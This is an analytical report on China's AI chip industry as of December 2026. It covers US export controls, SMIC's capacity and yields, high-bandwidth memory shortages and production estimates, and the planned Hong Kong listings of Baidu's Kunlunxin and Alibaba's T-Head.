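The Chinese designer Biren relied on TSMC to make its first chip, the BR100, which had more than 77 billion transistors and used a 7-nanometre (nm) process, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Foundries label each generation of their technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. Biren lost access to TSMC when the US put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*.

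According to Biren's prospectus (2025), the company may keep using restricted goods it obtained before it was added to the US Entity List, but needs a US licence to get more of them or newer versions. Biren recorded a "special loss" of 108.7 million yuan on certain assets in 2023, about 1.75 times its revenue that year. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* attributes the loss partly to the Entity Listing.

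Biren has since become more dependent on one supplier, which its prospectus summary doesn't name. That supplier accounted for 20% of its purchases in 2023 and 35% in the first half of 2025. The top five accounted for 64%. Biren says only that its suppliers are mainly Chinese materials providers and contract manufacturers, so investors can't assess the largest one.

Moore Threads also does not name its foundry in the risk summary of its prospectus (2025). The company says the Entity Listing limits its purchases of American materials and its use of design tools and licensed circuit designs that contain American technology. It has changed its supply chain in response, and warns that switching suppliers may raise its costs. It also has to pay suppliers in advance. These prepayments rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1.13 billion yuan in June 2025, and the company would need more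 cash if suppliers asked for a larger share up front or took longer to deliver.

MetaX wasn't among the companies added to the US Entity List in October 2023. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had submitted less powerful chip designs to TSMC to stay within the US limits. MetaX has since arranged to make its C600 series in China. A person in the supply chain told 郑 that MetaX therefore faces a lower risk of interruption than competitors still moving their newest chips to Chinese production lines. MetaX doesn't name the suppliers it pays in advance.

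The US rule of November 2026 closed another route. Until then, a foreign foundry could make a Chinese company's chip at 16 nm or below if the foundry confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Now either the designer must first get a ruling from BIS, the US export agency, that the chip is unrestricted, or the foundry must get a licence. According to unconfirmed market reports, TSMC has suspended affected orders and Samsung has told some Chinese customers to wait. TSMC did not answer 郑's questions about this.

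Large AI processors often exceeded 30 billion transistors anyway, so the rule affects phone, car and networking chips more. But the designers of those chips may now turn to SMIC, where they would compete with AI companies for the same production lines.

### SMIC's output and yield

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry with a 7 nm-class process, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). SMIC doesn't publish the output of its advanced lines, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, modelled SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026, the newspaper *Nikkei*, citing unnamed sources, put China's 7 nm and 5 nm output below 20,000 wafers a month, according to *China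 Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (TrendForce, 2026).

The first figure is the production lines' capacity and the second is their actual output. SemiAnalysis may also count somewhat older processes as advanced. Neither difference clearly explains the whole gap, so the calculations below use both numbers.

SMIC's process is slow because the company lacks the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine lines. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the finest patterns in several passes, and each extra pass takes time and risks misalignment. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.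 By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

Yields are harder to establish. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's main AI chips, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. Cambricon may still be able to sell some of the other 80%, because designers often switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell it as a slower model. The yield therefore depends on whether it includes only perfect chips or every chip the company can sell.

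SMIC has little room for more orders. It used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second. It also slowed its engineering and research work to fill urgent orders, which may delay improvements in yield. Lin Meibing, an analyst at the research outlet ICTIME, said Chinese foundries had already allocated nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027.

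### From wafers to finished chips

Engineers call each piece of silicon cut from a wafer a die. Large dies cost more partly because fewer fit on a wafer, on top of their lower yield. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is roughly

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI uses a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those dies work, the defect rate is about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

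The table applies that rate to Huawei's Ascend 910C and its newer Ascend 950, which each use two large processor dies. It also uses Epoch AI's assumption for the 910C that 80% of packages work after assembly. SMIC's real defect rate is unknown, and TSMC made many of the dies in actual 910Cs.

| Step | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each processor die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
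| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Pairs of working dies from 1,000 wafers | 7,100 | 25,200 |
| Finished chips after packaging losses | 5,700 | 20,200 |

Huawei cut the processor area by 40%, and in this example it gets about three and a half times as many chips from the same wafers. By Epoch AI's measure, each 950 has about five-eighths of the computing power of a 910C, so the total computing power is about 2.2 times as high.

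Each chip also needs memory. One version of the 950, the 950DT with 96 gigabytes, uses four stacks of HBM, so

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (pairs of working dies) and (HBM stacks ÷ 4)

Suppose Huawei has 1,000 wafers and 40,000 memory stacks. The wafers supply 25,200 pairs of dies, but the memory is enough for only 10,000 packages, of which 8,000 work. Another 40,000 stacks would double the output, while another 1,000 wafers without more memory would add nothing.

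Huawei's actual position seems to be similar. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.07 million 950s of all versions in 2026. At the yields in the table, that would take about 4,400 wafers a month, which is 22% of *Nikkei*'s upper figure for output or 10% of SemiAnalysis's figure for capacity at the end of 2025. Phones use advanced wafers too, and making 40 million of the processors in Epoch AI's example would take about 10,000 a month. SMIC therefore doesn't have wafers to spare for everyone, but Huawei can probably get enough to use all the HBM available to it.

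### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is difficult to manufacture because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of working and bonding correctly, only 66% of the stacks will work.

Chinese companies stocked up on HBM before the US controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks, most of them for Huawei, and expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Chinese chipmakers also buy HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

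The main domestic alternative is CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. In August 2026 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200. In October two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One said the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production by the end of the year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November.

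Huawei is less open about its memory. It sells chips with what it calls its own HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer, Downing noted. Tom's Hardware wrote that Huawei had developed the memory with CXMT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, the version Huawei expected to sell the most of in 2026, probably uses something closer to the low-power memory used in phones. That would explain why the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Denglin made a similar compromise.

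Lifting the US controls might not end the shortage quickly. Lin said Nvidia and foreign cloud companies had already reserved almost all the HBM3E that foreign manufacturers will make in 2027. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, does not expect memory supply to match demand until the middle or second half of 2028 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

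### Packaging, design software and machines

Packaging is the easiest of these steps for China to do at home. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged simpler chips for decades, and Epoch AI notes that US controls don't cover many of the machines they need for newer techniques. JCET raised its 2026 investment plan from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mainly to expand advanced packaging, 郑 reported. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to CoWoS, TSMC's advanced method of joining a processor to its HBM, as severely constrained. Having enough packaging capacity also doesn't ensure that a company can package the largest AI chips reliably.

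Three suppliers dominate the software for designing and checking chips. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens of Germany runs its chip-software business from the United States. The US government ordered them to stop selling to China in May 2025 and lifted the order about five weeks later, but sales to companies on the Entity List still need licences. A designer that already has the software can often keep using it without updates. Old versions become less useful as foundries introduce new processes, though SMIC's slow progress delays this. Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier, covers some design work well but can't yet replace all the American tools for the most advanced digital chips.

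Chipmaking machines are a more lasting problem. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines, and it has never delivered one to China. Chinese manufacturers such as Naura and AMEC make good equipment for etching wafers and adding thin layers, but SMEE, a Chinese maker of lithography machines, is far behind ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to have much effect before 2030.

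Even the chipmaking machines China is allowed to buy arrive slowly. Zhao said popular equipment takes 16 to 24 months to deliver, and the scarcest takes longer. Late deliveries reduced SMIC's capital spending to $1.09 billion in the third quarter. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would restrict machine sales further.

### How many chips is China making?

Most forecasts estimate chip output from the supply of a scarce input. Epoch AI added up the memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026 and calculated how many chips it would support. It estimated 750,000 950PRs with non-HBM memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and another 80,000 with smuggled HBM. JP Morgan bases its estimates on the wafers entering SMIC's factories. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives JP Morgan's estimates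 for Cambricon, and TechRadar relays Bloomberg's report of Cambricon's plans.

| Who counted what | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Huawei chips produced | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC, all Chinese cards shipped | 1.65 million | about 1.3 million in the first half, including AMD's |
| DIGITIMES, high-end Chinese accelerators | about 900,000 | 2.1 million |
| JP Morgan, Cambricon chips from SMIC | 25,000–30,000 | 300,000–350,000 |
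| Bloomberg, Cambricon's planned output | 142,000 | 500,000 |
| Epoch AI, Nvidia chips worldwide | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. IDC includes weak cards that DIGITIMES leaves out. JP Morgan counts a chip when its wafer enters the factory, so many of the chips it counts for 2026 won't reach customers until 2027. Its low figure for 2025 covers only SMIC. Cambricon may also have sold chips from older stock.

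Shipments provide a partial check on production estimates. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in 2025, very close to Epoch AI's production estimate. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so reaching 1.5 million for the year would take about 930,000 in the second half, which is possible but a large increase. Cambricon shipped about 100,000 cards in the first half, so Bloomberg's figure of 500,000 for the year looks unachievable. According to TrendForce, ByteDance alone has reportedly ordered 200,000 Cambricon chips in advance.

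The gap is much wider in computing power than in chip numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will match the arithmetic speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's. The amount of smuggled memory is especially uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate speculative.

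Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power China produces. All Chinese designers together would then make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, or 5% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so China could be self-sufficient with far less than Nvidia's total. But one million H200s, half the number Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026, would have provided nearly as much computing power as all Chinese designers could supply.

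### Competing with Huawei for capacity

Fifteen Chinese chipmakers want space on SMIC's 7 nm-class lines, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Huawei has the strongest position because it buys large volumes for both phones and AI, and a foundry learns more about its process from a long run of one design than from small batches of many. Huawei is also building its own factories, which its partner SiCarrier will operate, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. 郑's supply-chain source expects Huawei to deliver the most Chinese AI chips in 2027, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, with smaller shares for the others.

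Chinese HBM is shared even less equally. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and everything from XMC, a much smaller manufacturer. If that is enough for 240,000 Huawei chips, the remaining memory would supply about 70,000 chips with the same memory capacity from all other Chinese designers combined. Cambricon alone shipped more than that in six months. Unless Epoch AI overestimates Huawei's share, the other companies must depend heavily on stockpiles, unofficial imports or other kinds of memory.

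The listed designers have some advantages. Beijing has reason to keep several suppliers in business, and internet companies may prefer not to buy from Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing. Smaller dies also give better yields. But Biren's 166, like Huawei's products, uses two dies per chip, so extra wafers produce fewer finished chips than they would for a single-die design with the same die size.

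### Can money from shareholders relieve the shortage?

The six newly listed chip designers could not pay for a factory expansion like SMIC's. They raised about $4 billion in their IPOs, most of it for research, while SMIC spent $8.1 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, TrendForce reported. SMIC planned to add capacity for about 40,000 large wafers a month in 2026, after adding 50,000 in 2025, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. Those figures include older processes as well as advanced ones.

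The chipmakers can use cash to secure supplies ahead of their rivals. Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have all spent heavily on prepayments or stockpiles of parts, which helps them keep delivering when supplies run short. A company with cash can also prepare a second version of its chip for another foundry. But if Moore Threads outbids Biren for 1,000 wafers, China gains only if Moore Threads gets more computing power from each wafer than Biren would have. SMIC has also raised its prices, so part of the shareholders' money goes to the foundry without producing extra chips.

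Over several years, the money can do more to increase supply. Prepayments give a supplier cash and some assurance that customers will use a new production line. Research can produce designs that have smaller dies or need less HBM. Investment in suppliers also helps, and CXMT itself now trades in Shanghai. But suppliers still have to wait for machines, and SMIC already has money it can't spend until they arrive.

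### The forecasts

Optimists expect China to expand quickly despite the controls. *Nikkei*'s sources say the government wants 7 nm and 5 nm output to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years, with SMIC and Hua Hong leading the increase. TrendForce describes a further target of 500,000 additional wafers by 2030, whereas Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* gives 500,000 a month as the total. Both targets come from unnamed sources and depend on manufacturers getting enough equipment and achieving good yields with it.

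More wafers would also require much more memory. If a quarter of 100,000 monthly wafers went into chips like the 950DT, they would produce about six million chips a year at the yields in the earlier example, and those chips would need some 30 million HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make two million stacks in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

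Chinese industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) consider the move to domestic chips irreversible and expect much larger breakthroughs within three years. TrendForce forecasts that Chinese designers will hold nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, but there could still be a severe shortage, because that share compares their sales with Nvidia's rather than with demand.

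Sceptics compare China's output with Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind and that the US should keep its controls. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch assumes that SMIC can't get beyond a 5 nm-class process this decade and that Nvidia keeps improving its chips on schedule. Ten times as much smuggled memory would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

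In Epoch AI's most favourable case for 2030, Chinese manufacturers greatly expand memory production and use 30% of it for HBM, and Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s a year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but it would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. Much depends on how quickly CXMT improves. Raising its HBM3E yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would give it nearly three times as many usable stacks from the same number of wafers.

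## Why would Baidu and Alibaba list their chip units?

Baidu and Alibaba want their chip units to raise their own money, reward engineers with shares in the chip business and sell more chips to other companies. Both parent companies plan to keep control of their units. Baidu's unit, Kunlunxin, applied to list in Hong Kong on 1 January 2026, and Alibaba's T-Head applied on 11 September. Neither had listed by early December. Both applications are confidential, so most figures for the units' sales and value come from press reports.

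### What a spin-off changes

In the kind of spin-off that Baidu and Alibaba plan, the unit creates new shares and sells them to investors. The unit receives the money, and the parent receives none of it directly. The parent keeps the shares it already has, but they become a smaller part of the company. Baidu owned 57.67% of Kunlunxin in May 2026, according to DoNews. If the new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, Baidu's stake would fall to

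57.67% × (1 − 0.10) = 51.9%

Kunlunxin could sell about 13% of itself before Baidu lost its majority. It has also begun preparing for a Shanghai listing, and selling 10% in each listing would leave Baidu with 46.7%. A parent can often control a company with less than half the shares, but the other shareholders could outvote it if they united. T-Head could sell a much larger share before Alibaba lost its majority, because Alibaba owns all of it.

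A separate listing would let the parents spend less of their own money on chips. Baidu argued in its announcement of 2 January 2026, *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin*, that Kunlunxin could raise both equity and debt independently. Baidu has reason to want this because its growing AI cloud business needs expensive chips. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% in the third quarter of 2026, while Baidu's total revenue fell 1% to 30.8 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

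Shares in a chip unit give its engineers a clearer reward than shares in the parent. If a unit worth 5% of its parent doubles in value, the parent's shares should rise by about 5%, while the unit's own shares would double. Moore Threads, MetaX and the other listed chip designers can already offer shares in a chip company to the engineers Baidu and Alibaba want to hire.

Baidu also argued that a separate listing would show Kunlunxin's value and attract investors who want to own an AI chip business but not a search engine. Investors seem to have agreed at least partly. 每日经济新闻 reported that Baidu's Hong Kong shares were up more than 8% on 29 June, after news of a high target value for Kunlunxin.

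Winning customers is harder, because the most promising ones compete with the parent. Tencent and ByteDance, for example, might worry that Baidu could learn their plans from their orders, or take the first chips for itself when supplies are short. A listing would help a little. Hong Kong requires a listed company to disclose its regular dealings with a controlling shareholder, set annual limits on them, and get its other shareholders' approval for the largest. Tencent could then see how much Kunlunxin sold to Baidu, but Baidu would still control Kunlunxin.

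Both parents have good reasons to keep some control of their chip units. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November that its own chips let it integrate hardware, cloud services, models and applications better and steadily reduce costs, as reported in 澎湃新闻's *李彦宏：继续推进昆仑芯上市流程* (2026). Those benefits depend on Kunlunxin continuing to design chips with Baidu's needs in mind, which its other shareholders would not always choose.

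### Hong Kong's rules on spin-offs

Hong Kong regulates spin-offs under Practice Note 15 of its listing rules. The parent must get the exchange's agreement before the unit applies to list. It normally has to wait three years after its own listing and keep enough business to justify staying listed. It must also show that the two businesses are clearly separate and that the unit can run itself.

The parent's shareholders vote only on large spin-offs, generally those that reach 25% of the parent on measures such as assets or revenue. Alibaba expects the T-Head spin-off to be below 5% on every measure. Baidu described the Kunlunxin spin-off as "insignificant" relative to Baidu's own total assets, revenue and gross profit. That is probably accurate, since Kunlunxin's reported 2025 revenue was a small part of Baidu's 129.1 billion yuan. But investors may value a chip business far more highly than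 its sales suggest.

Under paragraph 3(f) of the practice note, a parent must normally guarantee its shareholders access to the unit's shares. It can give them some of its existing shares in the unit or let them apply for shares in the offering ahead of other investors. The exchange excused Baidu and Alibaba from this requirement. Both have many American shareholders and argued that guaranteeing them shares would require the unit to hold a public offering in the United States and register it with the securities regulator there. Alibaba added that Chinese law restricts the sale of shares issued before an IPO, which would make it impractical to give shareholders its existing T-Head shares.

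Baidu also pointed out that its primary listing was on Nasdaq, which has no similar rule. It has since added a primary listing in Hong Kong, which took effect around 1 September, according to 第一财经. The change probably doesn't weaken Baidu's case, because Alibaba already had primary listings in both the US and Hong Kong when it received the same waiver.

Baidu's and Alibaba's shareholders will own the chip units indirectly, through the parent companies. They will not automatically receive shares in the units, and any who want them will have to apply like other investors.

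This matters most if the unit sells its shares too cheaply, as Moore Threads probably did. Suppose Kunlunxin sells a tenth of itself for US$5 billion and the share price doubles on the first day. At the higher price, it could have raised the same money by selling a twentieth. Baidu would then have kept 54.8% instead of 51.9%, a difference worth about US$2.9 billion. Baidu's shareholders could have recovered some of that by buying guaranteed shares at the offer price.

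### How Kunlunxin separated from Baidu

Kunlunxin grew out of a Baidu team that began building AI accelerators in 2011, though 杨 dates the unit to 2012. It became a separate company in 2021 and raised money from outside investors at a valuation of about 13 billion yuan. A later private round raised US$283 million and valued it at 21 billion yuan, DoNews reported.

On 5 December 2025, the day Moore Threads began trading, news organisations reported that Kunlunxin was planning an IPO. Two days later, Baidu's *Voluntary Announcement* (2025) confirmed only that the company was assessing a spin-off and gave no assurance that one would happen. Kunlunxin filed its application on 1 January 2026. By then it had become a joint-stock company, the legal form it needed to sell shares to the public.

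Baidu (2026) said the spin-off was part of an effort to "unlock the value" of its AI businesses. It had not decided how many shares Kunlunxin would sell or how far Baidu's own stake would fall.

### Kunlunxin's sales and outside customers

DoNews reported that Kunlunxin's revenue was more than 1 billion yuan in 2024 and more than 2 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is low for the number of cards it shipped. IDC counted 116,000 Kunlunxin cards that year, so 2 billion yuan would be only about 17,000 yuan a card. Cambricon shipped the same number and had revenue of about 56,000 yuan a card. At that rate, Kunlunxin's revenue would have been about 6.5 billion yuan.

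One possible explanation is that "more than 2 billion" was a cautious minimum. Kunlunxin may also sell cheaper cards, or supply Baidu at a low internal price. Internal prices matter a great deal in a spin-off. If Baidu pays 10,000 yuan more for each of 50,000 cards, Kunlunxin's annual profit rises by 500 million yuan before tax, while Baidu's costs rise by the same amount. The group's total profit is unchanged, but the unit looks more valuable to new investors. Kunlunxin would have to disclose its sales to Baidu in a prospectus, and investors could compare those prices with what other customers pay.

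Kunlunxin has customers outside Baidu. It has won orders worth about 1 billion yuan from the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, according to DoNews. 杨 reported that one of The Information's sources said Tencent was already a customer, and there had been earlier rumours that ByteDance was considering Kunlunxin's chips. If the source is right, at least one of Baidu's competitors was willing to buy before any listing. Tencent also owns about a fifth of Enflame, so it may be using Kunlunxin as a second supplier.

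### The US$50 billion target

On 28 June 2026 The Information, citing two sources, reported that Kunlunxin was aiming for a valuation of US$50 billion. That is about 341 billion yuan, or 16 times its valuation in the private round, and would make Baidu's 57.67% stake worth US$28.8 billion. The sources also described an unusual arrangement in which Kunlunxin asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Baidu did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which gave the target in Singapore dollars.

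In May, a summary on DoNews had put Kunlunxin's possible valuation at HK$50 billion, about an eighth of the US$50 billion target. The higher figure may reflect the rise in listed chipmakers' share prices, or it may be an opening position for negotiations. Until Kunlunxin publishes a price range, the target is what some people involved hoped for rather than a price investors have agreed to pay.

Hong Kong was a good place to try listing. Companies raised nearly US$44 billion from share sales there in the first half of 2026, according to *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026).

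### What happens if investors have to buy chips?

Accounts differ on how strictly investors were required to buy chips. The Straits Times wrote that they "have been asked" to, while *Baidu subsidiary Kunlunxin seeks US$50B IPO valuation* (Hess, 2026) described the purchases as a condition of taking part. *昆仑芯IPO* (中金在线, 2026) cites a source who told the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* that cornerstone investors had to buy 70 million yuan of chips to get 10 million yuan of shares. Chinese commentators call the arrangement *peihuo*, the term for making shoppers buy other goods before they can have a sought-after luxury handbag.

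Suppose an investor accepts those terms but has no use for the chips. It resells them for 63 million yuan, 10% less than it paid, and loses 7 million. Its 10 million yuan of shares have therefore really cost 17 million. More generally,

real price ÷ offer price = 1 + (chip purchases ÷ share purchases) × share of the chips' price lost

The table gives the result for the lowest and highest multiples in The Information's report.

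| Loss on reselling the chips | Chips worth 3 times the shares | Chips worth 7 times the shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 2.40 |

An investor that pays 1.7 times the offer price is in effect valuing Kunlunxin at US$85 billion, compared with the official US$50 billion. The shares would have to rise 70% above the offer price for the investor to break even, and a cornerstone investor can't sell for six months.

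A cloud company that would have bought the chips anyway, however, loses nothing, and when chips are scarce it may care more about the guaranteed supply than the shares. The condition therefore favours investors that run data centres or have close ties to companies that do. An ordinary fund would have to find a buyer willing to adapt its software to Kunlunxin's chips.

In the example, Kunlunxin gets 80 million yuan from the investor however it divides the price between chips and shares. But if the chips it sells for 70 million are worth only 63 million, the other 7 million is really a payment for shares. Recording that 7 million as chip sales increases both revenue and pre-tax profit by 7 million, since the chips cost no more to make. International accounting rules require companies to consider contracts together if they negotiated them as a package, so auditors might not accept the full 70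 million as revenue.

The arrangement could also cause trouble with Hong Kong's regulator. Its code of conduct bars the banks running a share sale from making arrangements that lead investors to pay different prices for the same shares. Kunlunxin's banks would probably have to show that the investors paid a normal market price for the chips.

Even when demand is real, sales figures can mislead shareholders if the condition changes when customers buy. Suppose Kunlunxin would normally sell 3 billion yuan of chips in the year of its IPO and 4 billion the next year. Investors buy an extra 2 billion in the first year, including 1.5 billion they would otherwise have bought in the second. Reported sales then halve from 5 billion yuan to 2.5 billion, although underlying demand grew by a third.

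The reported multiples are hard to apply to a large IPO. If Kunlunxin sold 5% of its shares at a US$50 billion valuation and cornerstone investors took half, they would buy about 8.5 billion yuan of shares. They would then have to buy 25.5 billion yuan of chips at a multiple of three, or almost 60 billion yuan at a multiple of seven. Even the lower figure would pay for about 456,000 cards at Cambricon's average price, which is nearly four times as many as Kunlunxin shipped in 2025 and more than it can quickly produce. If the report is accurate, the condition probably applies to only some investors, or lets them spread their purchases over several years.

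A prospectus would name Kunlunxin's cornerstone investors, describe their connections with the company and give details of its largest customers. Readers could then check whether any cornerstone investors are also large customers. Orders from those companies would be weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers that received no shares.

### T-Head's slower start

Alibaba took longer to commit. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026) reported on the spinoff plan in January and attributed a "listing window" for Chinese chip companies to US restrictions on Nvidia. Other reports that month described a restructuring in which employees would own part of T-Head before it considered an IPO. In March Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said there was no timetable for a listing.

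In June Alibaba more than tripled T-Head's registered capital, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples registered capital amid AI push*. Registered capital is the amount that a Chinese company's owners formally commit to it, and it is a poor measure of what the business is worth. *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026) notes that this was the first increase in more than three years. The increase gave T-Head a stronger balance sheet before it applied to list.

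T-Head filed on 11 September, the day Enflame began trading in Shanghai, but Alibaba didn't announce the filing until 10 November. Alibaba gave much the same reasons as Baidu and added that a listing would help T-Head get bank loans and help investors value the rest of Alibaba. The size and structure of the offering were still undecided, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026).

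Alibaba still owned all of T-Head at the time of the announcement, so the employee ownership reported in January had not happened, at least not as a direct shareholding. Alibaba may have promised staff shares at a later date, as many companies do before an IPO.

### Who uses T-Head's chips?

T-Head had shipped 560,000 of its Zhenwu AI chips by April 2026, up from an earlier reported total of 470,000, according to Yicai Global. These totals are cumulative, so they are consistent with IDC's count of 265,000 in 2025 and about 140,000 in the first half of 2026. If IDC counted the same products, T-Head must have shipped at least 155,000 before 2025.

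Wu said that more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud serve external clients, and that they run AI work for over 400 companies. The 60% figure measures use of the chips rather than T-Head's sales outside Alibaba. A carmaker that rents computing power from Alibaba Cloud is a customer of the cloud business, which owns the chips, so T-Head's accounts would probably show Alibaba as the buyer.

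The figure shows that outside companies are willing to run their software on T-Head's chips, but Alibaba Cloud chooses the hardware, and some clients may care only about the price and speed of the service. Sales to companies that put the chips in their own data centres would be better evidence that T-Head can compete without its parent. China Unicom appears to be at least one such customer. In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a China Unicom data centre with 16,384 T-Head cards, though Alibaba Cloud supplied them.

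A listing might not persuade Alibaba's main competitors to buy T-Head's chips. Alibaba Cloud would remain T-Head's sister company and biggest user, and in a shortage every chip sold to ByteDance would be one fewer for Alibaba. T-Head's board would have to balance Alibaba's interests with those of its new shareholders, who might prefer to sell to the highest-paying customer.

In November, institutions estimated that T-Head could be worth US$20 billion to US$30 billion, according to 东方财富网. That is at most 60% of the target reported for Kunlunxin, although T-Head shipped more than twice as many cards in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because T-Head's is an outside estimate and Kunlunxin's was reportedly the company's own goal. But the gap is hard to explain unless Kunlunxin earns far more per chip or its target was too ambitious.

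### Where the plans stand in December 2026

| | Kunlunxin | T-Head |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's stake | 57.67% | 100% |
| Hong Kong application | 1 January 2026 | 11 September 2026 |
| Shanghai | Preparation began in May 2026 | No plan announced |
| Reported valuation | US$50 billion target | US$20 billion–30 billion estimate |
| Listed? | No | No |

Rumours circulated in early November that Kunlunxin had postponed its IPO. Baidu denied them on 3 November, saying that the application was still at the confidential stage and that regulations prevented it from disclosing any progress, 每日经济新闻 reported. On 17 November Li said Baidu would continue with the listing and update the market at a suitable time, but neither he nor Baidu gave a date.

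Kunlunxin's application has taken longer than those of its smaller competitors. Hong Kong applications lapse after six months unless renewed, so Kunlunxin has presumably renewed its own at least once. But the first reports of the plan, in December 2025, said Kunlunxin would complete its IPO in 2027. It may also want to show investors its new M100 chip first, which Baidu expects to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026.

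Both units still need approval from the exchange's listing committee and must complete their filings with the CSRC. Trading could then begin within weeks, as it did for Denglin.

Parent companies can also cancel planned listings. In November 2023 Alibaba cancelled a spin-off of its cloud business, blaming uncertainty over US chip controls. Four months later it withdrew the Hong Kong application of its logistics unit, Cainiao, and offered to buy out the other shareholders, including employees, for up to US$3.75 billion. Alibaba wanted Cainiao to work more closely with its shopping businesses. It could use the same argument to keep T-Head private, since its cloud business and AI models depend on a steady supply of chips.

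## Are the share prices justified?

The shares still look expensive, although Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren have each lost more than half their value since their first day of trading. On 7 December 2026 Moore Threads was worth about 134 billion yuan, or 33 times its revenue over the latest four quarters. For that to be an ordinary multiple of its profit in 2031, its revenue would have to grow by about 54% a year until then. It is growing much faster than that now, but so are several competitors that rely on the same few factories to make their chips. Together, these companies would need more sales to justify their share prices than those factories can currently supply.

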